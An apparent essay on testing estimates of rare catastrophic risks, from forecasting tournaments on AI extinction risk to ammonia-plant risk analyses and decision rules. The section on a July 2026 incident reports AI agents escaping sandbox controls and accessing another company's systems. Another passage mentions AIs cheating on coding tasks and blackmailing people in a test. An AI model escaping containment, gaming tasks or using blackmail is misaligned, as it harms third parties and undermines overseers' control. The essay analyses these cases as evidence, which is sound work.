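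The correlation between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the data rule out a strong link between measured accuracy and risk estimates but not a modest one. The 38 questions also measure skill imprecisely, partly because several are about the same trend, and this makes any real link between skill and risk estimates look weaker.

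The best near-term forecasters in the tournament did not share a distinctive view of the long-term risks, so their record gives us no reason to choose one side. But even a precisely estimated correlation of zero between near-term accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk would not show that skill fails to carry over. To show that, someone would have to compare near-term accuracy with accuracy about 2100, which nobody can measure yet.

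The AI questions also tested only part of what the two sides disagree about. An estimate of extinction risk from AI can be written as

risk = chance of very powerful AI × chance of extinction if it exists

Test scores and mathematics medals are evidence about the first factor, so someone who underestimated them should probably expect powerful AI sooner. But these results provide little evidence about the second factor, which accounted for most of the later disagreement.

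### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

If outcomes will arrive too late, a tester can score forecasters against something available now. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster does best by predicting what another group of forecasters will say. A simple version is

penalty = (your forecast − the other group's median forecast)²

The method scores forecasters on how well they predict another careful group's answer. If everyone works hard and cannot coordinate, the best guess at that answer should be your own careful answer. Researchers tried the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and its forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

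The method rewards shared mistakes. Suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to put a risk at 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 2%. She minimises her penalty by saying 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so future forecasters can copy them with small adjustments. The range of estimates might then narrow without anyone learning anything about the risk.

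In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This result does not clearly support either side. Better judges may see less danger, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, and those who do so will score well if their own views are near the median. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which the same tendency would explain. The Covid-19 evidence is also only a partial guide, because forecasters of those policies could use data from an epidemic already under way.

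### Looking for earlier events that would move both sides

Another substitute is to find a near-term event that both sides agree would be informative. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

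Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers' new attention to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

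The participants then looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. To see how a crux works, take a concerned person who now puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. To be consistent, she must then raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't, since

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, and the same is true of a sceptic's. An event can therefore bring their estimates closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is and its outcome would change at least one of their estimates.

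One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The concerned group was more interested in research on controlling AI, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so the same evidence might not change both groups' minds.

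The small effect is less surprising given what the groups agreed on. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would do severe harm of some kind within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. If the sceptics are right about the date, we should expect an uneventful 2030 whether AI eventually proves safe or dangerous.

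### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme harms

Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan* (2007), doubts that even accurate probability forecasts help much with extreme harms. He disagrees with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters and who helped organise the 2022 tournament. Forecasters in tournaments mostly predict whether an event will happen, but the damage depends on how large the event is.

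Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 2% chance that a new epidemic will kill more than a million people. If death tolls above that threshold follow a power law with exponent a, the average toll of such an epidemic is

average toll = 1 million × a / (a − 1)

With an exponent of 1.5, the average is 3 million, and with 1.1 it is 11 million. The forecast of 2% is equally accurate in both cases, but the danger is nearly four times as great in the second. At an exponent of 1 or below, as in Clauset's curve for wars, the formula gives no finite average, and only the size of the world's population limits the toll. Taleb therefore prefers to reduce exposure to extreme events, for instance by stopping an epidemic early, without waiting for an estimate of its probability.

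Tetlock accepts the distinction, which he and Taleb set out in a short 2013 paper, but he does not think one has to choose between better forecasts and better protection. Governments cannot protect everyone against every imaginable disaster, so they need some idea of which dangers are more likely. He also argues that apparently unique events belong to broader classes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of a Greek exit from the euro, which no country had left. A forecaster could still compare an exit with other failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

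A tournament could also ask about several sizes of harm. In the epidemic example, the chance of more than 10 million deaths is 0.06% with the higher exponent and 0.16% with the lower one. Asking about such thresholds answers Taleb's objection in principle, but it would take roughly 5,000 comparable forecasts for the results to favour the right figure by 10 to 1. Tetlock's case is therefore strong for harms common enough to provide a track record, while Taleb's is stronger for the rarest, most extreme harms. Even for those, choosing which exposure to reduce first requires a judgement about likelihood, even if no one states it as a number.

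### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Taleb on the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They think estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy, because a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and none of them works for this risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and the proposed comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are little help in judging whether people could lose control of a highly intelligent machine. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths caused by AI are too few to show a trend, and that any trend would describe present technology rather than the future systems people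 worry about.

Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for how technology and governments will develop. The only other option is to trust the forecaster's judgement. But the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a track record can hardly show who exaggerates, since scores barely penalize overestimating the chance of very rare events.

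Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the figures, and that a government should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

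Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident in that claim. This is a good objection to the claim, but not to their view that policies should be worth having across a wide range of possible risks. Englander asks only that the range include high risks.

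In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends assigning probabilities even to unique events. In December 2021, forecasters on the Metaculus website gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that probabilities can track evidence better than conflicting newspaper articles do. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of political events, for which forecasters have a track record, so the example does not answer their argument about extinction.

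Her better argument is that numbers reveal what people believe. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-assisted cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the AI estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only called the risk "very unlikely". Numbers can therefore improve an argument about extinction even if they are too unreliable to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

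Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for three figures instead of a single probability: how far the evidence supports a catastrophe, how far it supports no catastrophe, and how much is ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or she might mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, since the evidence divides one to three in both cases. A policymaker would want to know which she meant. The three figures would make it clearer how experts disagree, but they are as hard to check against events as the single probability, so they don't help determine who is right.

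### Do theories of AI catastrophe make testable predictions?

Someone who distrusts the probabilities can still ask whether the theories behind them predict anything observable. Since 2025, the argument has centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training an AI with current methods gives it goals its developers did not intend and cannot predict. They expect such an AI, once it is powerful enough, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

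Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory makes no clear predictions about systems weaker than the one that kills us. Millions of people use AI every day, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this good behaviour as weak evidence, because developers train AI to appear friendly. The critics answer that one could explain away anybody's kindness like this, including that of a colleague who brings biscuits to the office. They also have a rival theory, which is that training shapes an AI's behaviour fairly predictably and that developers can find and fix faults from one version to the next. (The three run a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they say their critics accuse them of endangering the world.)

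S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no present AI could survive without people or take over, so even an AI with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. This defence is coherent, but if good behaviour by weak systems has a probability close to 100% under both Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and its rival, no amount of it can help us choose between them. The good behaviour then doesn't count against their theory, but the bad behaviour they cite supports it only if that behaviour is less likely under the rival theory.

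They cite examples including an AI that cheated on programming tasks, one that blackmailed people in a test and one that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues say that these are human vices, which fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. S.K. answers that some oddities, such as one chatbot's fascination with spirals, are not human, and that human-like drives would not be very reassuring. Both sides chose their interpretations after seeing the behaviour, so they accommodated the evidence rather than predicting it.

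Whether a theory can be tested also depends on the rival it is compared with. The theory that AI will become powerful and then dangerous makes very different predictions from the theory that AI will never become powerful, and recent progress favours the first. Before any disaster, though, its predictions differ much less from those of a theory that AI will become powerful and stay controllable. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and treats the case as unsettled. That is fair if the observations so far are about equally likely whether powerful AI will become dangerous or stay controllable.

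### An incident in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 provides a partial test. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and accessed another company's systems without authorisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

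How strongly the Hugging Face incident supports one theory of risk over another depends on how probable each theory made such an event before July. Many commentators thought it supported the more alarming theories. *OpenAI trained its models for months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it an early version of the events that set off the disaster in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called it a perfect example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended.

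Neither side seems to have published a figure. The incident fits the claim that training produces unintended goals. But in November 2025 Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI earns credit by means its developers did not intend, among the most plausible future risks. An AI that breaks rules to succeed at a test is close to that description, although Barnett and colleagues did not predict anything this serious. One of the independent investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that she had not expected the incident, and called it a major warning shot.

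Some invented probabilities show how the comparison would work.

| Theory | Chance of a similar incident by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training produces unintended goals, and developers will lose control | 50% |
| Training produces faults, which developers can find and fix | 25% |
| Training already makes AI do reliably what developers intend | 2% |

On these figures, the incident was twice as likely under the catastrophe theory as under the theory of fixable faults, and at least 12 times as likely under either of them as under the theory of reliable AI. Someone choosing only between the first two theories, who gave the catastrophe theory a 10% chance before the incident, should now give it about 18%. They should stay at 10% if they think both theories made the incident equally likely.

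The incident is good evidence against complacency about current training, but only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction. Both remaining theories are consistent with people discovering and stopping AI agents this capable. They disagree about whether people will still be able to do this when agents are much more capable.

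## What should guide the choice when outcomes cannot decide?

Two theories can differ on the risk of a future disaster while giving nearly the same probability to everything seen so far. This is true of the two theories about a chemical plant, which put the yearly chance of a gas leak at 1% and 0.1%. It would take 254 years without a leak to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1, but the company has to decide now whether to pay for better protection. It can look for other reasons to prefer one theory, or for a decision that makes sense under both.

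### Kuhn's criteria

In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities of a good theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new discoveries. Kuhn argued that scientists who accept the whole list can still disagree, because the criteria are imprecise and sometimes conflict. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than the old earth-centred system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the physics of the time. It explained the general pattern of planetary motion more simply, but astronomers who used it had to do just as much calculation. Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values, which influence a choice without dictating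 it.

Nobody can check accuracy directly for a harm that almost never happens, so the choice would have to rest on the other four criteria. The seismic gap theory did well on all four. It fitted plate tectonics, it was simple, it applied all round the Pacific, and researchers kept finding uses for it, but its forecasts failed. One failure doesn't make the criteria worthless, but a theory can evidently satisfy them and still be a poor guide to where the danger is.

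Consistency is most useful for ruling theories out, since probabilities that contradict each other cannot all be right. Agreement with accepted science is less decisive. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the physics of heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the planet.

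Broad scope helps if a theory of a rare harm also covers common ones, because people can test it on the common ones. Fruitfulness is a reason to keep working on a theory, but not to rely on it when deciding whether to build a town.

Simplicity protects against overfitting, and AIC penalises each extra parameter. But a simple model of a complicated system may leave out whatever causes the disaster. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox" in which adding more of the real processes to a model makes it harder to tell whether a test of the model means anything. She cites O'Neill's 1973 analysis of models that track radioactive material through ecosystems. Adding variables reduced the systematic bias, but the measurement errors in each variable accumulated and made the predictions less certain. If an analyst multiplies four independent quantities, each uncertain by a factor of two either way,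 the product is uncertain by a factor of about four. With sixteen such quantities, it is uncertain by a factor of about sixteen. Dropping twelve of the sixteen would make the answer look more precise without making it more reliable.

### Testing the parts

If nobody can test the whole model, someone may still be able to test its parts. Suppose workers at the chemical plant overfill a tank about once a year. The alarm fails to sound on 1% of these occasions, and operators who hear no alarm overlook the rising level 10% of the time. The yearly chance of a leak is then

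1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But perhaps the operators have come to rely on the alarm and never check the level themselves. They will then miss every overfill that the alarm misses, so the chance that both miss an overfill is 1%.

No amount of counting overfills or testing the alarm will help the company choose, because both theories use the same figures for them. It needs to test whether operators notice an overfill without the alarm, which is where the theories differ. It could stage an overfill with harmless liquid and the alarm switched off. If the operators miss it, the result favours the 1% theory by 10 to 1, as much as a real leak would. If they notice it, they do sometimes check, so the 1% theory is wrong as it stands.

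A single exercise can therefore be more informative than two centuries without a leak. It has weaknesses, since operators who suspect an exercise will be more alert than usual. It also provides no evidence about leaks that start in some other way, and the American reactor study of 1975 went wrong mainly by leaving causes out. (Near misses have a similar limitation.)

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

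Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) point out in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* that several industries rely on quantitative risk analysis, but relatively few researchers have studied whether it is valid. According to Saxton's (2022) summary of their review, analysts can check a risk analysis against operating experience, a parallel analysis of all or part of the same system, or the judgement of independent experts. Operating experience is usually too short to help with rare accidents.

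From 1998 to 2001, a European project tried parallel analysis on a large scale. Seven teams from regulators, consultancies, research institutes and a university assessed the same ammonia storage plant. They had the same documents, visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports how much their results differed. The distances below show how far the ammonia cloud would travel in bad weather before becoming too dilute to kill.

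| Accident | Lowest estimate of frequency | Highest estimate of frequency | Reach of deadly cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 200–680 m |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 125 years | 118–2,300 m |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 100 million years | Once in a million years | 250–4,755 m |
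| Pressurised tank ruptures | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 77,000 years | 570–3,800 m |

The estimates for the truck's unloading arm differ by a factor of about 14,000. Whatever the true frequency is, at least one team must have been wrong by a factor of 118 or more, because 118 is the square root of 14,000. The teams also calculated how many people an accident could affect at a frequency of once in 100,000 years. Their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. (The organisers had invented a dense population near the plant, to make differences easier to see.)

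Much of the disagreement came from judgement. Teams considered different lengths of pipe and different causes of failure, and some ignored that certain equipment was in use only part of the time. Some teams took different failure rates from the same data source. Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams. A single assessment can therefore badly mislead readers about how much its authors know, even if it includes a margin of error.

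The teams agreed better about which accidents were more likely. All six that calculated probabilities ranked the sudden rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident on a common list. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, without estimating how likely each failure was. It ranked the same rupture among the most likely accidents. It also ranked the failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, though four of the other teams had ranked it as the most likely.

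A later Dutch exercise found less disagreement. *Benchmark risk analysis models* reported that five sets of tools gave results about a factor of ten apart for an invented plant, and that they differed most where the prescribed method was poorly described. Such differences prove that at least one result is wrong. The report considered further improvement difficult unless the official handbooks became legally binding. Binding handbooks would make analysts agree, but if a handbook contained an inaccurate failure rate, they would all be wrong. Agreement between teams is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed.

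### Who reviews the reviewers?

Expert reviewers can catch some mistakes before anyone relies on an assessment. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Analysis Quality Test Battery* (2019) gives them a long checklist and requires them to address every item, if only to record that it doesn't apply. A checklist makes it harder to overlook a standard question, but reviewers still have to judge the answers. Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, and his co-authors describe telling good risk assessments from bad ones as a black art.

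Analysts can test the experts themselves. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) discuss the Classical Model, in which an analyst first asks experts questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts give a range for each answer, and those whose ranges are well calibrated and narrow get more weight on the question the analyst needs answered. Officials used the method during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. In a review of 33 professional studies, Colson and Cooke held back some of the test questions and found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the studies.

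These experts have a good record on questions whose answers are known, but as with the superforecasters, their skill may not carry over to events that have never happened.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Reviewers may also find no flaw because they share the authors' blind spots. Ord and colleagues propose including this possibility in the risk estimate. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument for its low probability is sound. Then

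P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is 1 in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the authors refined their calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 1%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. A number that small is much less informative than an estimate of how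 likely the argument behind it is to be wrong.

Error rates in other work give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs. One safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

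The last number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Past experiments are little help. Even if physicists had run 30 earlier colliders without a disaster, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 10% per collider, which is too high to be reassuring. Ord and colleagues think we have very little idea what the number is for the Large Hadron Collider. They calculate that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They think a separate argument is needed to show that the risk is that low.

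A reasonable starting point is the probability that an informed person would give if the report had never been written. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and many flaws make little difference. For example, the safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider cited the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic rays as evidence that collisions were safe. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. (If Thomas is right about anthropic reasoning, this was less of a flaw than it seemed.) Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit of 2 in a billion.

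A second argument can also reduce the flawed-argument term. Physicists first argued that any black holes made at Geneva would evaporate at once. They then argued that if black holes did not evaporate and could quickly consume the Earth, similar ones made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if both arguments fail. If the second fails in only one in a hundred of the cases where the first does, the term falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. If the second fails in half of those cases because the two arguments share so much physics, the term only halves.

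One objection is that a flaw could make the true risk lower as well as higher. Ord and colleagues reply that this is right for ordinary probabilities, but that when a report gives a risk of 1 in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils but is less helpful for a new technology when experts disagree about whether a mechanism is plausible, because they are then disagreeing about the last number in the formula.

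### Good enough for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that testers should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, instead of whether it is true or accurate in general. Adequacy depends on how well the model represents the system, and also on who is using it, by what method and in what circumstances. Rykiel had a similar idea of validation, but Parker treats adequacy as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. A good fit to past data supports that hypothesis only if the fit concerns something that matters for the purpose.

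The ammonia plant shows why this is useful. The six teams' rankings might have been adequate for deciding which accidents to study first, but their distances were not adequate for deciding where to allow houses, because one team's figure would have kept people 570 metres from the pressurised tanks and another's 3,800 metres. Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012), in *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment*, similarly start from how engineers and regulators use risk figures and work out what properties the figures need. Starting from the use makes it clearer what to test, but it can't supply the evidence. If the purpose is to show that a leak will happen less than once in a million years, nobody can observe whether the model was adequate.

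### Better forecasts and worse decisions

Even where outcomes are plentiful, the model with the best forecasts may not be the best one to act on. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) demonstrates this with simulated fisheries. In one, a manager sets fishing levels for herring and striped bass while protecting cormorants, which eat the herring. Half of the manager's score depends on the cormorants and a quarter on each catch. Model A forecasts the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, but a manager who follows it gets only 38% of the best attainable score. A manager who follows Model B gets almost the full score, even though the actual numbers fall well outside the range the model predicted.

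Boettiger explains the result with a simpler fishery with one species. The best policy there is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest, and to catch the growth. Some invented numbers, in thousands of tonnes, show what can go wrong.

| Fish left in the sea | True yearly growth | Growth under Model 1 | Growth under Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | 17 |
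| 60 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 80 | 12 | 6 | 11 |

Model 2 is closer to the truth in every row, but it puts peak growth at 40, so a manager who trusts it leaves 40 in the sea and catches 16 a year. Leaving 60 would bring in 20 a year, and a manager who trusted Model 1 would do that, because Model 1 has the peak in the right place even though it gets every figure wrong by half. The manager who trusts Model 2 expected to catch 17 and caught 16, so he will see no reason to doubt it.

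In Boettiger's fishery simulation, a manager began 99% confident in the model that led to good decisions, then updated on how well each of two models forecast. After one round, the manager was almost certain of the other model. Catches and fish stocks both ended up lower than if the manager had ignored the new data. Including 42 models instead of two helped only slightly.

The trap arises only when every available model is wrong, because the true model would have both the best expected score and the best policy. Boettiger also says that his examples cannot show how common the problem is. But no risk model is exactly true, so testers should at least grade models on the feature that the decision depends on, which in the fishery is the stock size at which growth peaks. A manager could also try leaving more fish in the sea for a few years. At a stock of 60, growth would be 20 instead of the 16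 that Model 2 implies, which would reveal the mistake. The experiment would mean a few smaller catches for a fishery, but an experiment at a nuclear plant could do far more harm.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the possibility of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

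Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. She described pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. The slides alone don't determine whether a pathologist should risk a false alarm by counting doubtful slides as tumours or risk missing a real danger by not counting them.

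Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to people who know the consequences. Otherwise values get mixed up with beliefs, and nobody can separate them afterwards. If an analyst who believes a risk is 0.1% reports 1% to be on the safe side, and a regulator then adds her own safety margin, they have counted the same caution twice. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the probability is correct.

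Jeffrey seems right that the final figure should reflect what the analyst believes. Douglas is right that analysts can't avoid judgement in reaching it, and the ammonia teams' results depended partly on how cautious each team was. Analysts should therefore record such choices so that others can change them and see how the result changes. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend this for assumptions in general, though they admit that it is difficult to report all of them.

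The harm a mistake could do should affect what people do, even if it doesn't affect what they believe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the larger a possible disaster, the lower the probability at which we should take it seriously. It points out that we can't avoid relying on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Critics of such principles worry about "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gets their way by describing a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify any precaution. The principle is therefore safest where there is independent evidence that the disaster could happen.

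### Averaging over theories, or hedging between them

Suppose a safeguard at the chemical plant costs 5 a year and would prevent any leak, and a leak would cost 1,000. If w is the weight the company gives to the 1% theory, and the rest goes to the 0.1% theory, its expected yearly loss without the safeguard is

1,000 × [w × 0.01 + (1 − w) × 0.001] = 1 + 9w

This is more than 5 when w is above 4/9, or about 44%, so the company should buy the safeguard even if it thinks the 1% theory is slightly less likely than its rival. The company needs to choose between the theories only if a leak would cost between 500 and 5,000. Below that range, the safeguard is not worth buying under either theory, and above it, the safeguard is worth buying under both.

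Averaging in this way uses whatever evidence there is about the theories, but it needs a value for w. People who distrust such weights may prefer a robust choice, one that does tolerably well under each theory. One version minimises the largest regret, where regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice under the same theory. Suppose the company could also pay 2 a year for extra inspections that prevent half of all leaks.

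| Choice | Expected yearly cost under the 1% theory | Expected yearly cost under the 0.1% theory | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Inspections | 7 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Full safeguard | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The inspections are not the best choice under either theory, but they have the smallest maximum regret. Averaging also selects them if w is between 1/3 and 5/9. The two methods disagree when the evidence clearly favours one theory. If w is 10%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 1.9, compared with 2.95 for the inspections, but the robust rule still selects the inspections because it does not use the weights.

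This makes the robust rule easy to manipulate. If someone proposes a third theory with a 10% yearly chance of a leak, doing nothing would cost 100 under it and the inspections 52, so the rule switches to the full safeguard however weak the case for the new theory is. A company that averaged the costs, giving the new theory a weight of 1% and the 0.1% theory a weight of 99%, would still do nothing. But averaging has the opposite weakness, because leaving the third theory out effectively gives it a weight of zero. Boettiger thinks the forecast trap is most likely when the set of models is too narrow, and suggests, as one remedy, looking for policies that perform acceptably across as wide a range of models as possible.

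The company can use both methods without settling which is better. It can find the weights at which its decision changes, here 1/3 and 5/9, and check whether the evidence places w clearly on one side of each. If it does, averaging gives a clear answer. If reasonable people put w anywhere from 20% to 70%, the inspections are a sensible compromise, because they never cost much more than the best choice. The calculation assumes the company could survive a loss of 1,000. If a leak would bankrupt it, or kill people living nearby, it has good reason to pay for the full safeguard even when w is below 5/9.
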